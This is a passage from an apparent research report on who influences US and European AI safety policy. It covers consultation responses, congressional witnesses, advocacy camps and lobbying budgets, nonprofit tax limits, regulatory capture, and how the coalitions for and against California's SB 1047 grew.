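Tran and colleagues sorted the remaining respondents into six types and used a language model to extract their citations. Checked against 101 hand-marked comments, the extraction scored between 0.81 and 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers compared the types at equal length. The last column converts their ratios into the expected number of citations in a comment of typical length.

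| Type of respondent | Citations compared with business | Expected citations |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Governments | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. This is some evidence against the theory that companies use consultations to overwhelm regulators with technical material, though companies can also supply such material in meetings. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, so a company that sends a letter with little detail may be leaving the detailed argument to its association.

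The study's title comes from a distinction between issue advocates, who use evidence to promote one policy, and honest brokers, who use it to widen the range of options. Tran and colleagues class civil society organisations as honest brokers because they cite many sources of every type. The data do not fully support this classification, because the researchers did not examine what each citation was for. A campaign group could cite 40 sources that all support a ban. Some organisations also cite their own work heavily. 38 respondents accounted for 55% of all citations to an organisation's own material, and 13 of them were civil society organisations.

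### Consultations closer to AI safety

Governments have also held consultations on subjects closer to AI safety, but far fewer people have responded. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States. The table adds the Action Plan, Canada's consultation and a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared for the state. The share of individuals in Canada's consultation comes from BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*.

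| Consultation | Open | Responses | From individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, responsible AI | 1 June–4 August 2023 | 510 | 36% of those published |
| Colombia, AI roadmap | 29 January–6 February 2024 | 73 | 1% |
| US, open model weights | 20 February–27 March 2024 | 326 | 74% |
| US, AI Action Plan | 6 February–15 March 2025 | 10,068 | about 92% |
| California, frontier AI report | from March 2025 | over 60 | at most 25% |
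| Canada, AI strategy | 1–31 October 2025 | over 11,300 | 83% |

The American request on open model weights and the Californian report are the most relevant to AI safety. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model and remove its safeguards, so the US government asked about the risks and benefits of allowing publication. It received 326 comments, about 3% as many as the Action Plan did. Some of the individuals who replied disagreed with the safety groups. Aaronson and Moreno found that the anonymous ones strongly favoured open models.

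California's draft attracted even fewer submissions, about 60, with academia, industry and nonprofits each sending at least a quarter. A quarter is only about 15, so the nonprofit share could represent a few dedicated groups. Few people or organisations commented on frontier AI in early 2025, even in the state where most of the leading developers are based and which had nearly enacted a frontier safety law the year before.

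Publicity and effort by officials make some difference. Australia's consultation received more responses than the US request on open weights, although Australia has less than a tenth of the American population. The Australian government allowed two months for comments and held roundtables and an online town hall. The consultation also overlapped with an official inquiry's report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made people more willing to comment. News coverage of it could plausibly have increased participation, but one case isn't enough to separate that effect from those of the longer deadline and the extra events.

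Colombia allowed nine days for responses and announced the consultation on social media only five days before it closed. Academics sent 42 of the 73 responses. The 1% figure for individuals is misleading because the form asked people for their line of work and the researchers grouped them by their answers.

More than 160 organisations and experts signed a letter against Canada's short deadline, according to OpenMedia's *Canada's Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*. Even so, if the 83% applies to all the submissions, about 1,900 came from people answering for an organisation. That is two and a half times the organisational total for the American Action Plan, from a much smaller country. Canadian organisations seem interested in AI when the government asks a broad question.

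### Who gets invited to testify

Witnesses testify at congressional hearings by invitation. Committee staff look for suitable witnesses, and the chair has the final say over most of them. Since 1970, the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings between 1960 and 2018, and sorted the witnesses by the kind of organisation they came from.

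| Affiliation | Share of witnesses |
|---|---|
| Federal agencies | 25.0% |
| Businesses, trade associations and agriculture | 17.0% |
| State and local government | 10.6% |
| Congress itself | 9.8% |
| Membership associations | 9.4% |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% |
| Unions | 2.3% |
| Others | 10.0% |

Even after excluding witnesses from government, courts and schools, companies and their associations made up only about a third of those who testified, compared with 82% of the AI lobbying that Public Citizen counted. A nonprofit that could never match a company's lobbying budget may still be invited to testify alongside companies, but committees invite few witnesses and choose them for their own reasons.

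Who is invited to testify depends partly on the stage a policy has reached. When a hearing had no bill attached, committees invited more people from think tanks, universities and federal agencies, who could help them understand a subject. When there was a bill to promote, they turned to unions, trade associations and membership groups, who could speak for the people it would affect. A shortage of unions at an early AI hearing would therefore be weak evidence that unions were uninterested.

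Party control also affects who is invited to testify. Committees called fewer federal agency officials under divided government than when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, especially on the president's priorities. They called more academics, think tanks and Congress's own experts instead.

The committees' own expertise has also affected whom they invite. In 1995, a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and emerging technology. Ban and colleagues found that the committees most reliant on Congress's internal information then invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses, rather than more to replace the lost advice. Without staff who knew the field, they may have struggled to choose whom to ask.

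These records end in 2018, before Congress took much interest in frontier AI. When Sam Altman called for regulation at a Senate hearing in May 2023, he testified beside an IBM executive and Gary Marcus, an academic critic of the industry. When he called for restraint in regulating AI at another Senate hearing in May 2025, all four witnesses were company executives, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. The 2025 hearing was not about a particular bill, so the historical pattern would suggest a panel of academics and officials, but the panel of executives suited the chair's deregulatory aims.

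Two hearings are too few to establish a trend, but Tran and colleagues also describe industry's advantage in congressional testimony on AI as enormous, citing a study of the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024. Whether a safety group is invited depends heavily on who chairs the committee, so its absence from a witness list is poor evidence that it chose not to testify.

### Europe's open invitation

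In 2024 the European Commission's AI Office invited companies, academics, campaign groups and other interested parties to help draft a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code describes how developers of these models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening session that September.

Three of the four working groups dealt with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, so most of the agenda was AI safety. The fourth covered transparency and copyright, which may have attracted many of the participants. Still, turnout was far larger than California's on a similar subject. One likely reason is that the European code would help developers comply with a law already in force, while California's report only offered advice.

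The invitation was open, but model developers had more access than other participants. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the drafts, and other participants sent them comments. Developers could also send comments, and they had separate workshops with the chairs.

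## How do the advocates differ in aims and resources?

Organisations in this debate have very different mixtures of money, expertise, access, supporters and public trust. In Europe, for example, separate workshops gave AI developers an advantage that would not appear in any lobbying budget. The organisations' aims also vary too much to fit on a single scale from strict to light rules.

### The main camps

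*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sorts American AI politics into six groups: the Tech Right, AI Safety, AI Ethics, AI Populists, MAGA Populists and Pragmatists. The Pragmatists shape the text of bills rather than campaigns. Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, updated the guide just after the November 2026 elections. Schneier's older scheme, in *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, had only three groups, which included people worried about far-future risks and people alarmed by problems that chatbots and deepfakes already cause.

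Gage groups the OpenAI president's political money with the Tech Right and Anthropic's with AI Safety. This grouping is useful for following election spending, but the two companies also share interests, so the table below lists frontier developers as a separate camp. It also separates groups that want to halt development from those that want to regulate it. Many of the policy aims come from submissions to the White House's 2025 consultation, summarised in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025).

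| Camp | Examples | What they want from the law | Main funding | Main resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI: preemption and voluntary standards; Anthropic: government testing and export controls | Investors and customers | Technical knowledge, access |
| Venture investors and trade associations | Andreessen Horowitz, NetChoice | Light federal rules that override state laws | Investment profits, member companies | Money |
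| Groups focused on catastrophic risk | Public First Action, Encode | Transparency, oversight, whistleblower protection | Foundations, wealthy donors, Anthropic | Specialist staff and, recently, money |
| Civil rights and AI ethics groups | Center for Democracy and Technology, Electronic Frontier Foundation | Protection of individual rights, limits on government use of AI | Foundations, companies, individual members | Legal expertise |
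| Populists on the left | Guardrails Alliance | Binding rules and less political power for AI companies | Unions, AI company employees | Members, voters |
| Populists on the right | Senator Josh Hawley and allies | Limits on children's use of chatbots and on data centres | No dedicated super PAC | Voters |
| Groups that want a pause | Future of Life Institute, PauseAI US | A halt to the most advanced development | Wealthy individuals | Volunteers, publicity |

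In their own documents, some organisations take positions associated with more than one camp. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned the White House against licensing AI, agreeing with much of the industry on one of the strictest safety proposals. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group, wanted a ban on AI systems that violate civil rights, which seems to belong to AI ethics, but it also asked for full funding of the AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing body, and for federal oversight of how companies develop advanced AI. Encode, a youth-led group, wanted both protection for whistleblowers at AI companies and criminal penalties for sexual deepfakes.

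Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, is even harder to place. In its lobbying report for July to September 2024, the group described its main subject as "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024), which almost anyone could support. Legis1 puts the group between companies that want light rules and advocates who warn of extinction. In Gage's terms, it could belong to AI Safety or the Pragmatists.

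The division between AI safety and AI ethics became widely known in March 2023, according to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training frontier systems for at least six months. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from researchers already working on AI's harms to society, who thought the letter neglected those harms. Bristow and colleagues describe the two communities as overlapping, and the submissions two years later support this.

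### How frontier developers disagree

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state bills such as SB 1047, and proposed voluntary standards, with an easier path to government contracts for companies that took part. Google also wanted the federal government to override state AI laws. It opposed holding developers responsible when customers misuse their models, and opposed disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets. Anthropic wanted tests for national security risks and tighter export controls on chips. All three companies wanted more energy infrastructure.

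The split over state laws soon became public. In June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised the proposed moratorium on them in the New York Times, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that he also visited Congress to support a ban on sending powerful Nvidia chips to China. That ban would cost Nvidia sales and could slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in it as well as a stated concern for security.

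By autumn 2026 the developers' public positions had become more similar. OpenAI's executives were calling for federal safety rules. On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an agreement at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Infobae reported that President Trump called the agreement morally binding, which means no court can enforce it.

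OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the agreement, but he and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that this was a personal donation, and Brockman has written that being pro-AI doesn't mean being against regulation. The two positions can be compatible, since a company may want both a federal law it can accept and a Congress that would reject a stricter one. Leading the Future says it favours a strong national framework, so the disagreement is over what the framework would require and whether it would override state laws.

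Venture investors have their own commercial reasons to oppose strict rules. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI and in many smaller companies, told the White House that onerous rules would make it harder for "Little Tech" to compete with large platforms. Trade associations speak for members with many other concerns. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, used the AI consultation to ask the government to settle antitrust cases against major AI investors.

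### How the critics disagree

In October 2025, safety advocates argued about whether to accept federal preemption of state AI laws in exchange for federal rules on frontier AI. The writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht proposed giving the industry broad preemption, even if this meant breaking with allies who cared more about children or jobs. Transformer, a newsletter whose editor favours regulation, argued in *A deal not worth making* that this trade was unworkable. Supporters of a moratorium on state laws had failed to find even 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time, and each exemption added to win over Democrats would lose Republicans. Transformer suggested a narrower trade in which federal transparency and testing rules would replace only the state laws on frontier safety.

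The difference matters to the rest of the coalition. A civil rights group could accept the narrow trade, which would leave state laws on biased hiring software in place, but would have good reason to oppose the broad one. People who want AI development halted might object to both, since transparency and testing rules would let development continue.

Populists on the left, as Gage describes them, think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. Guardrails Alliance, one of their political groups, wants to make AI companies' money a political liability for candidates who take it. It draws support from the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and employees of AI companies. On the right, critics worry about American workers, family life and the power of a small elite. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*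 finds their proposals sometimes vague, particularly on jobs, where stronger protection for workers would be awkward for Republicans. The critics are more specific about restricting data centres and children's access to chatbots.

Neither kind of populist has to believe that AI could escape human control. A populist might lose interest in a frontier safety bill that left AI companies as powerful as before, while a group focused on catastrophic risk might support it.

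### Comparing the budgets

The table compares reported spending on federal lobbying. Meta's figure comes from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), Nvidia's from Infobae and the Center for AI Policy's from Legis1. Anthropic's figure is one-quarter of the $3.1 million it reported for 2025.

| Organisation | Period | Lobbying per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | July–September 2025 | $5.8 million |
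| Nvidia | 2025, average | $1.5 million |
| Anthropic | 2025, average | about $780,000 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | July–September 2024 | $230,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | January–March 2025 | $77,591 |

Meta spent about 75 times as much on lobbying as the Center for AI Policy, but this overstates the gap in AI lobbying because Meta also lobbies on privacy, trade and taxes. The gap between advocacy groups and developers was also much narrower at first. At its rate for the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation would have spent $920,000 in a year, more than the $720,000 Anthropic spent in 2024. The developers then raised their spending quickly. Nvidia's spending, for example, rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025.

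The advocates' total budgets are closer than their lobbying budgets. Lucidodata's *AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION LTD*, which draws on tax data, shows the safety group's revenue rising from $502,000 in 2023 to $5.2 million in 2024. ProPublica's *Association For Competitive Technology* lists 2024 revenue of $15.5 million for that technology trade association, about three times as much. The trade association works on many subjects, so the safety group may well have had more to spend on AI.

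Election fundraising has further changed how the advocates' resources compare. Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to three super PACs, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). By then the AI safeguards side was no longer poor, though campaign money does not put experts in congressional offices.

Reported totals can also include pledges that donors never pay. Pigman wrote that Leading the Future raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported $50.1 million for the year, based on official filings. The larger figure probably includes pledges. Reuters later cited a New York Times report that the Brockmans had backed out of giving a second $25 million.

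### Why charities lobby so little

American tax law limits lobbying by many nonprofits, even when they have the money to do more. Charities are exempt from tax under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and donors can deduct their gifts. In return, charities may not support or oppose candidates, and lobbying may not be a substantial part of their work.

"Substantial" is vague, so most charities can choose a test based on spending instead. Under that test, a charity may spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its mission each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that. A charity that spends $2 million a year can therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying. It can use at most a quarter of that, $62,500, to urge the public to contact legislators.

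A charity's lobbying allowance is capped at $1 million a year, which it reaches when it spends $17 million a year overall. Congress set this cap in 1976 and has never adjusted it for inflation. Anthropic now spends twice the cap on lobbying in a single quarter.

Much of what charities do to influence policy doesn't count towards their lobbying limit. They can comment on agency rules, testify when a committee invites them in writing, and publish balanced research. This helps explain why civil society groups are more visible in consultations and hearings than in lobbying reports.

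Groups that want to lobby without a limit usually organise under section 501(c)(4), as Americans for Responsible Innovation and Public First Action have. Donors can't deduct gifts to these groups as charitable contributions. For a donor whose deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a $100,000 gift costs $65,000 after tax if it goes to a charity, but the full amount if it goes to a lobbying group. Private foundations face a penalty tax if they earmark grants for lobbying. Donors who care about AI safety therefore have a financial reason to fund research, even if they think advocacy would do more good.

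### Depending on a few donors

The Center for AI Policy was a 501(c)(4) group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. In 2025 its executive director, Green-Lowe, appealed publicly for help, writing that traditional donors had declined to fund its work and that it would have to close within 30 days. The group announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that it was winding down, and Transformer reported in June that it had shut for lack of funding. In its last full quarter, it spent about as much on lobbying as Anthropic did every nine days that year.

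Donors were still funding AI safety advocacy when the Center for AI Policy closed. The Alliance for Secure AI launched in the same week that Transformer reported the closure, and Americans for Responsible Innovation later hired an outside lobbying firm. Donors may have preferred groups with milder demands. But they may instead have been put off by the Center's management, since it had hired too quickly and two members of its founding team had left early.

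An advocacy organisation's survival can depend on a handful of people. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes how much depends on one funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It is the most influential institution in effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible that took up AI risk early. Other groups have to consider the opinions of a funder that large, even if it never gives them instructions.

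Public First Action has more donors, but Anthropic supplied $20 million of the $80 million it had raised by June 2026. Gage put Anthropic's total at $40 million in November. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, Anthropic barred the group from using its first gift to influence federal elections. Transformer therefore reasoned that at least $5.5 million the group had passed to super PACs must have come from other donors, whom the group has not named.

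Funding from Anthropic would make it harder for a group to support a halt to Anthropic's work. Public First Action, which received a donation from Anthropic, asks for transparency and stronger oversight, which Anthropic also supports. This agreement could be a result of the donation or the reason for it.

The industry side depends on a few donors too. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, their firm and the Brockmans gave $75 million to Leading the Future. Hashim and Irwin (2026) found in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Industry advocates are less vulnerable to losing a donor overall, because OpenAI and Anthropic pay their lobbyists from company funds and don't have to ask a foundation for money each year.

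### Access, voters and trust

Small groups can gain access to policymakers by hiring people who already have it. Of the two lobbyists named in Americans for Responsible Innovation's 2024 report, one had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and the other a senior counsellor in the White House budget office. Technology companies also hire from these offices.

Public attention can also help advocates reach lawmakers. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction risk from AI, used to struggle to interest members of Congress. After the warnings of September 2026, about six representatives came with questions to a meeting he had planned with one, according to an interview quoted in Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. This is only one anecdote, but the larger audience took Soares no extra effort.

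Money may also buy less influence when many voters are following an issue. Leicht, in *the devil you know*, argues that the tech right gained its influence in the Republican Party through contributions, and that this works best for policies few voters notice. There aren't many software engineers, and most live in places that Republicans won't win, but populists concerned about jobs bring in voters in important states. If Leicht is right, growing public attention would weaken the investors' main resource and strengthen the populists'.

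Public trust is harder to measure. Public First Action counts public opinion as its advantage over Leading the Future, and polls show support for regulation. But people who distrust AI companies may not trust the groups that criticise them, especially if they learn that an AI company is funding some of the criticism.

### Regulatory capture

Critics of the industry fear that its resources will lead to regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition excludes good rules that companies persuaded officials to adopt and bad rules that officials wrote without industry influence.

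Wei and colleagues interviewed experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024, but nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They asked which channels of influence mattered most. These came up most often across the 17 interviews:

- Agenda-setting (15 interviews) means steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China.
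- Advocacy (13) includes private meetings, dinners and briefings.
- Academic capture (10) works through research funding and access to computing power, which can influence what scholars study.
- Information management (9) means withholding facts about AI systems or publicising only favourable ones.
- Status (7) leads officials to defer to famous executives and to engineers.
- Media capture (7) works through influence on news coverage.

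Several of these channels involve technical knowledge. One interviewee, who had worked in Congress, said companies like to fight over technical details because they know far more about them than anyone else. Only one interviewee mentioned overwhelming officials with information, which fits Tran and colleagues' citation counts.

In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account of regulatory capture, established companies seek heavy regulation to keep out competitors. Most of the experts feared the opposite, that industry would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. One was doubtful because AI developers had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason is weaker now, since Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the value of OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Another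 thought such barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars, which is still a good objection.

Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured in early 2024, and the evidence since then is mixed. Only four named donations and gifts as an important channel. But Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance law, counted more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors ahead of the 2026 elections. That total includes Anthropic's gifts to the side that wants more regulation, so not all of it supports the fear that industry money will weaken the rules.

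Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry who advised the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, blames lobbying for the government's preference for mild signals over enforceable rules. But she also said that the industry's attempt to get Congress to block state AI laws had failed badly, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of Financial Times reporting. In June 2026 the government used export controls to halt the release of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. This makes it unlikely that the industry as a whole had captured the government, though the government may still have favoured some companies over others.

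The definition of regulatory capture is open to dispute because people want different things from regulation. The experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to economic competitiveness. A voluntary agreement on audits looks like capture to someone who puts safety first, but like good policy to someone who mainly wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

### The industry's reply

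The industry's allies answer that the safety movement is a wealthy lobby too. Two leaders of Leading the Future told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" wants to slow AI down and that they are building the counterforce, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Crozier (2026) reported in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* found that Encode and the Secure AI Project, which does not disclose its donors, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other.

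By Gage's count, super PACs for the safety and populist camps had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, against $27.9 million for the Tech Right. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore wrong about the elections when he said in October that all the money was on the side of no regulation. He was closer to the truth about lobbying, although Anthropic, one of the biggest spenders among AI developers, often sides with the safety groups.

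David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, went further and accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This is Stigler's version of capture. The accusation has some force, because a company that already tests its models carefully would lose little if the law made its competitors do the same, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described that motive. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, covers only models trained with enormous computing power, so its main burdens fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors rather than on startups.

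Zvi also argues against Sacks's theory on other grounds. If AI companies wanted to spread fear of extinction for their own benefit, they would encourage their employees to talk about it. He says they discourage it instead, and that the most worried employees feel they have to resign before speaking. A company that wanted to spread fear might still discourage its employees from talking because it preferred to control the warnings itself. However, Jacob Coxon criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and the pause that some groups want would stop Anthropic's work along with everyone else's.

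## Who joined the fights over particular AI safety bills, and at what stage?

Lobbying budgets show what an organisation can afford, while California's bill files help show when it decided to join the fight over a particular bill. Each time a committee considers a bill, its staff publish an analysis that normally ends with a list of the organisations for and against it, so most hearings produce a dated count of each side.

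### How the California lists work

An organisation gets onto the committee's list of positions on a bill by writing to the committee in time. Staff then record it as supporting the bill, opposing it, supporting it "if amended" or opposing it "unless amended". If nobody writes in time, staff note this, as they did for a data broker bill in the California Legislature's *SB 1104 (Cabaldon)*.

These lists include many more organisations than the hearings have time for. At a hearing on 2 July 2024, the chair allowed each side two main witnesses, with about two minutes each. Everyone else could give only their name, organisation and position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024).

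The lists are better evidence of when an organisation joined than of how much influence it had. A chamber of commerce with thousands of members counts the same as a small marketing agency, and a single letter can carry dozens of signatures. The lists can also be out of date. The Center for AI Policy closed for lack of money in the spring of 2025, but the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) still listed it as a supporter of the bill that September.

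### SB 1047 begins with a small circle

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology, according to a New York Times report quoted by Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill. The bill therefore seems to have come from personal contact with people worried about AI rather than from a surge of public concern.

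Three organisations sponsored California's SB 1047, which in that state means they promoted the bill from outside the legislature. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode, were worried about dangerous AI systems. Economic Security Project Action, a progressive group, had a strong reason to take part that had little to do with catastrophic risk. It wanted a public computing cluster so that academics and startups would depend less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The bill combined the two aims, apparently after a deal between the groups.

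As it stood in April, the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to models with similar abilities. Unless a developer could rule out dangerous capabilities before training, it would have to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the model down. The penalty could be up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

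The table shows how the numbers of supporters and opponents changed. The first two rows are counts from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with sponsors counted as supporters. The last row is based on Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, which reported that more than 150 organisations and individuals had opposed the bill, and that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate analysis. The supporter figure in that row is an estimate from this ratio.

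| Date | Stage | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April 2024 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 41 | 9 |
| 18 June 2024 | Assembly Privacy Committee | 39, plus 2 "if amended" | 19, plus 2 "unless amended" |
| Late August 2024 | Final Senate vote | roughly 50 or fewer | more than 150 |

Supporters outnumbered opponents by more than four to one in April and about two to one in June. By the end of August, opponents outnumbered supporters, almost entirely because the opposition had grown. Part of that growth came from counting individuals, such as members of Congress, who were not on the earlier lists, but far too few politicians were involved to account for about 130 new opponents.

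April's large majority of supporters overstates the strength of the bill's backing. Most supporters were small AI companies, safety research groups or student societies, including groups at Harvard and MIT. Only one was a union, a district council of iron workers. The nine opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade association, each of which represents many companies.

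### June brings the business coalition

All nine original opponents were still on the list in June, and ten more had joined them. Only two of the newcomers, the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had an obvious connection to the technology industry. The others included the California Land Title Association, the California Fuels and Convenience Alliance and the Flasher Barricade Association, whose name suggests a connection to roadworks.

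A bill on models costing over $100 million to train would have no obvious effect on companies that supply road barriers. These groups most likely signed a shared letter. The Chamber of Commerce wrote on behalf of a coalition of trade associations, and adding a name to its letter would have taken an ally almost no effort. The opposition may therefore have doubled through one organisation's work more than through ten separate decisions.

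The changes to the supporters' list are harder to interpret. The Service Employees International Union's California council, Chapman University and the Latino Community Foundation joined, while five earlier supporters were no longer listed. One of the five was the Future of Life Institute. Pluribus News still described it as a backer in September, so its absence was probably due to missing paperwork rather than a change of mind.

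The committee's amendments made the bill stricter in some ways and milder in others. The Chamber of Commerce had complained of a "catch-22" in which developers had to judge a model's safety before training it but had to train it to find out. The committee responded by removing the exemption that depended on this judgement, so every covered developer would have to assess its models. It also required outside audits from 2028. To reassure people who publish open models, it limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled.

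None of the largest AI developers was on the June list in its own name, even though the bill had passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The only venture capital firms on the list, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, supported the bill. Overall, the list showed broad support, and the opponents were mostly trade associations.

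### Companies, investors and members of Congress arrive

Large technology companies first appeared in the bill's record at the next committee. For the hearing of 2 July, staff recorded IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Every major AI company either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to an association that did, so their public arrival may show only that they no longer wanted to leave the lobbying to others.

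Investors were more visible outside the legislature. In June, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned on a podcast that other states would copy the bill. The firm then launched a website with a form letter for Californians to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, organised a letter in which founders said software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called that claim "categorically false".

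Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator on 1 July to dispute their statements. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August, calling his intentions "laudable" but saying the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the country's lead in technology. By mid-August, more than 130 founders had signed a letter with Y Combinator saying the bill could "kill California tech", according to Local News Matters (2024).

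Academics and a senior member of Congress came out against the bill within days. CalChamber (2024), the Chamber of Commerce's news service, listed three new sources of opposition in the week of 9 August: a commentary in Fortune by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li; a letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee; and a letter from AI researchers at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and London Breed, San Francisco's mayor, also opposed the bill.

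Opponents of the bill published a survey whose wording supporters considered badly biased. People from both sides then agreed on neutral wording for another survey, which found that Californians backed the bill by 62% to 25%, according to Astral Codex Ten. Nearly all the organisations new to the debate opposed the bill, which is strange if the public was driving them to join.

### The amendments and the veto

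The opposition won substantial changes. On 23 July Anthropic had offered possible support if the bill focused on holding companies responsible for catastrophes instead of penalising them before any harm occurred, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The Assembly's Appropriations Committee passed an amended version in mid-August. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, lists the main concessions:

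- the state would have less power to act before harm occurred;
- people who made false statements would no longer face criminal penalties for perjury;
- developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe;
- there would be no new state division to oversee them.

The changes persuaded Anthropic, which told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but did not persuade the business coalition. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent to legislators on 23 August, the coalition said that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. It opposed any state law of this kind and said that regulation should be national, though some other opponents may have wanted particular changes.

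Both houses passed the bill, by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to an encyclopaedia article titled *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The campaign had increased the number of senators voting against the bill from one to nine, but reduced the number voting for it only from 32 to 30. Opponents then had to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

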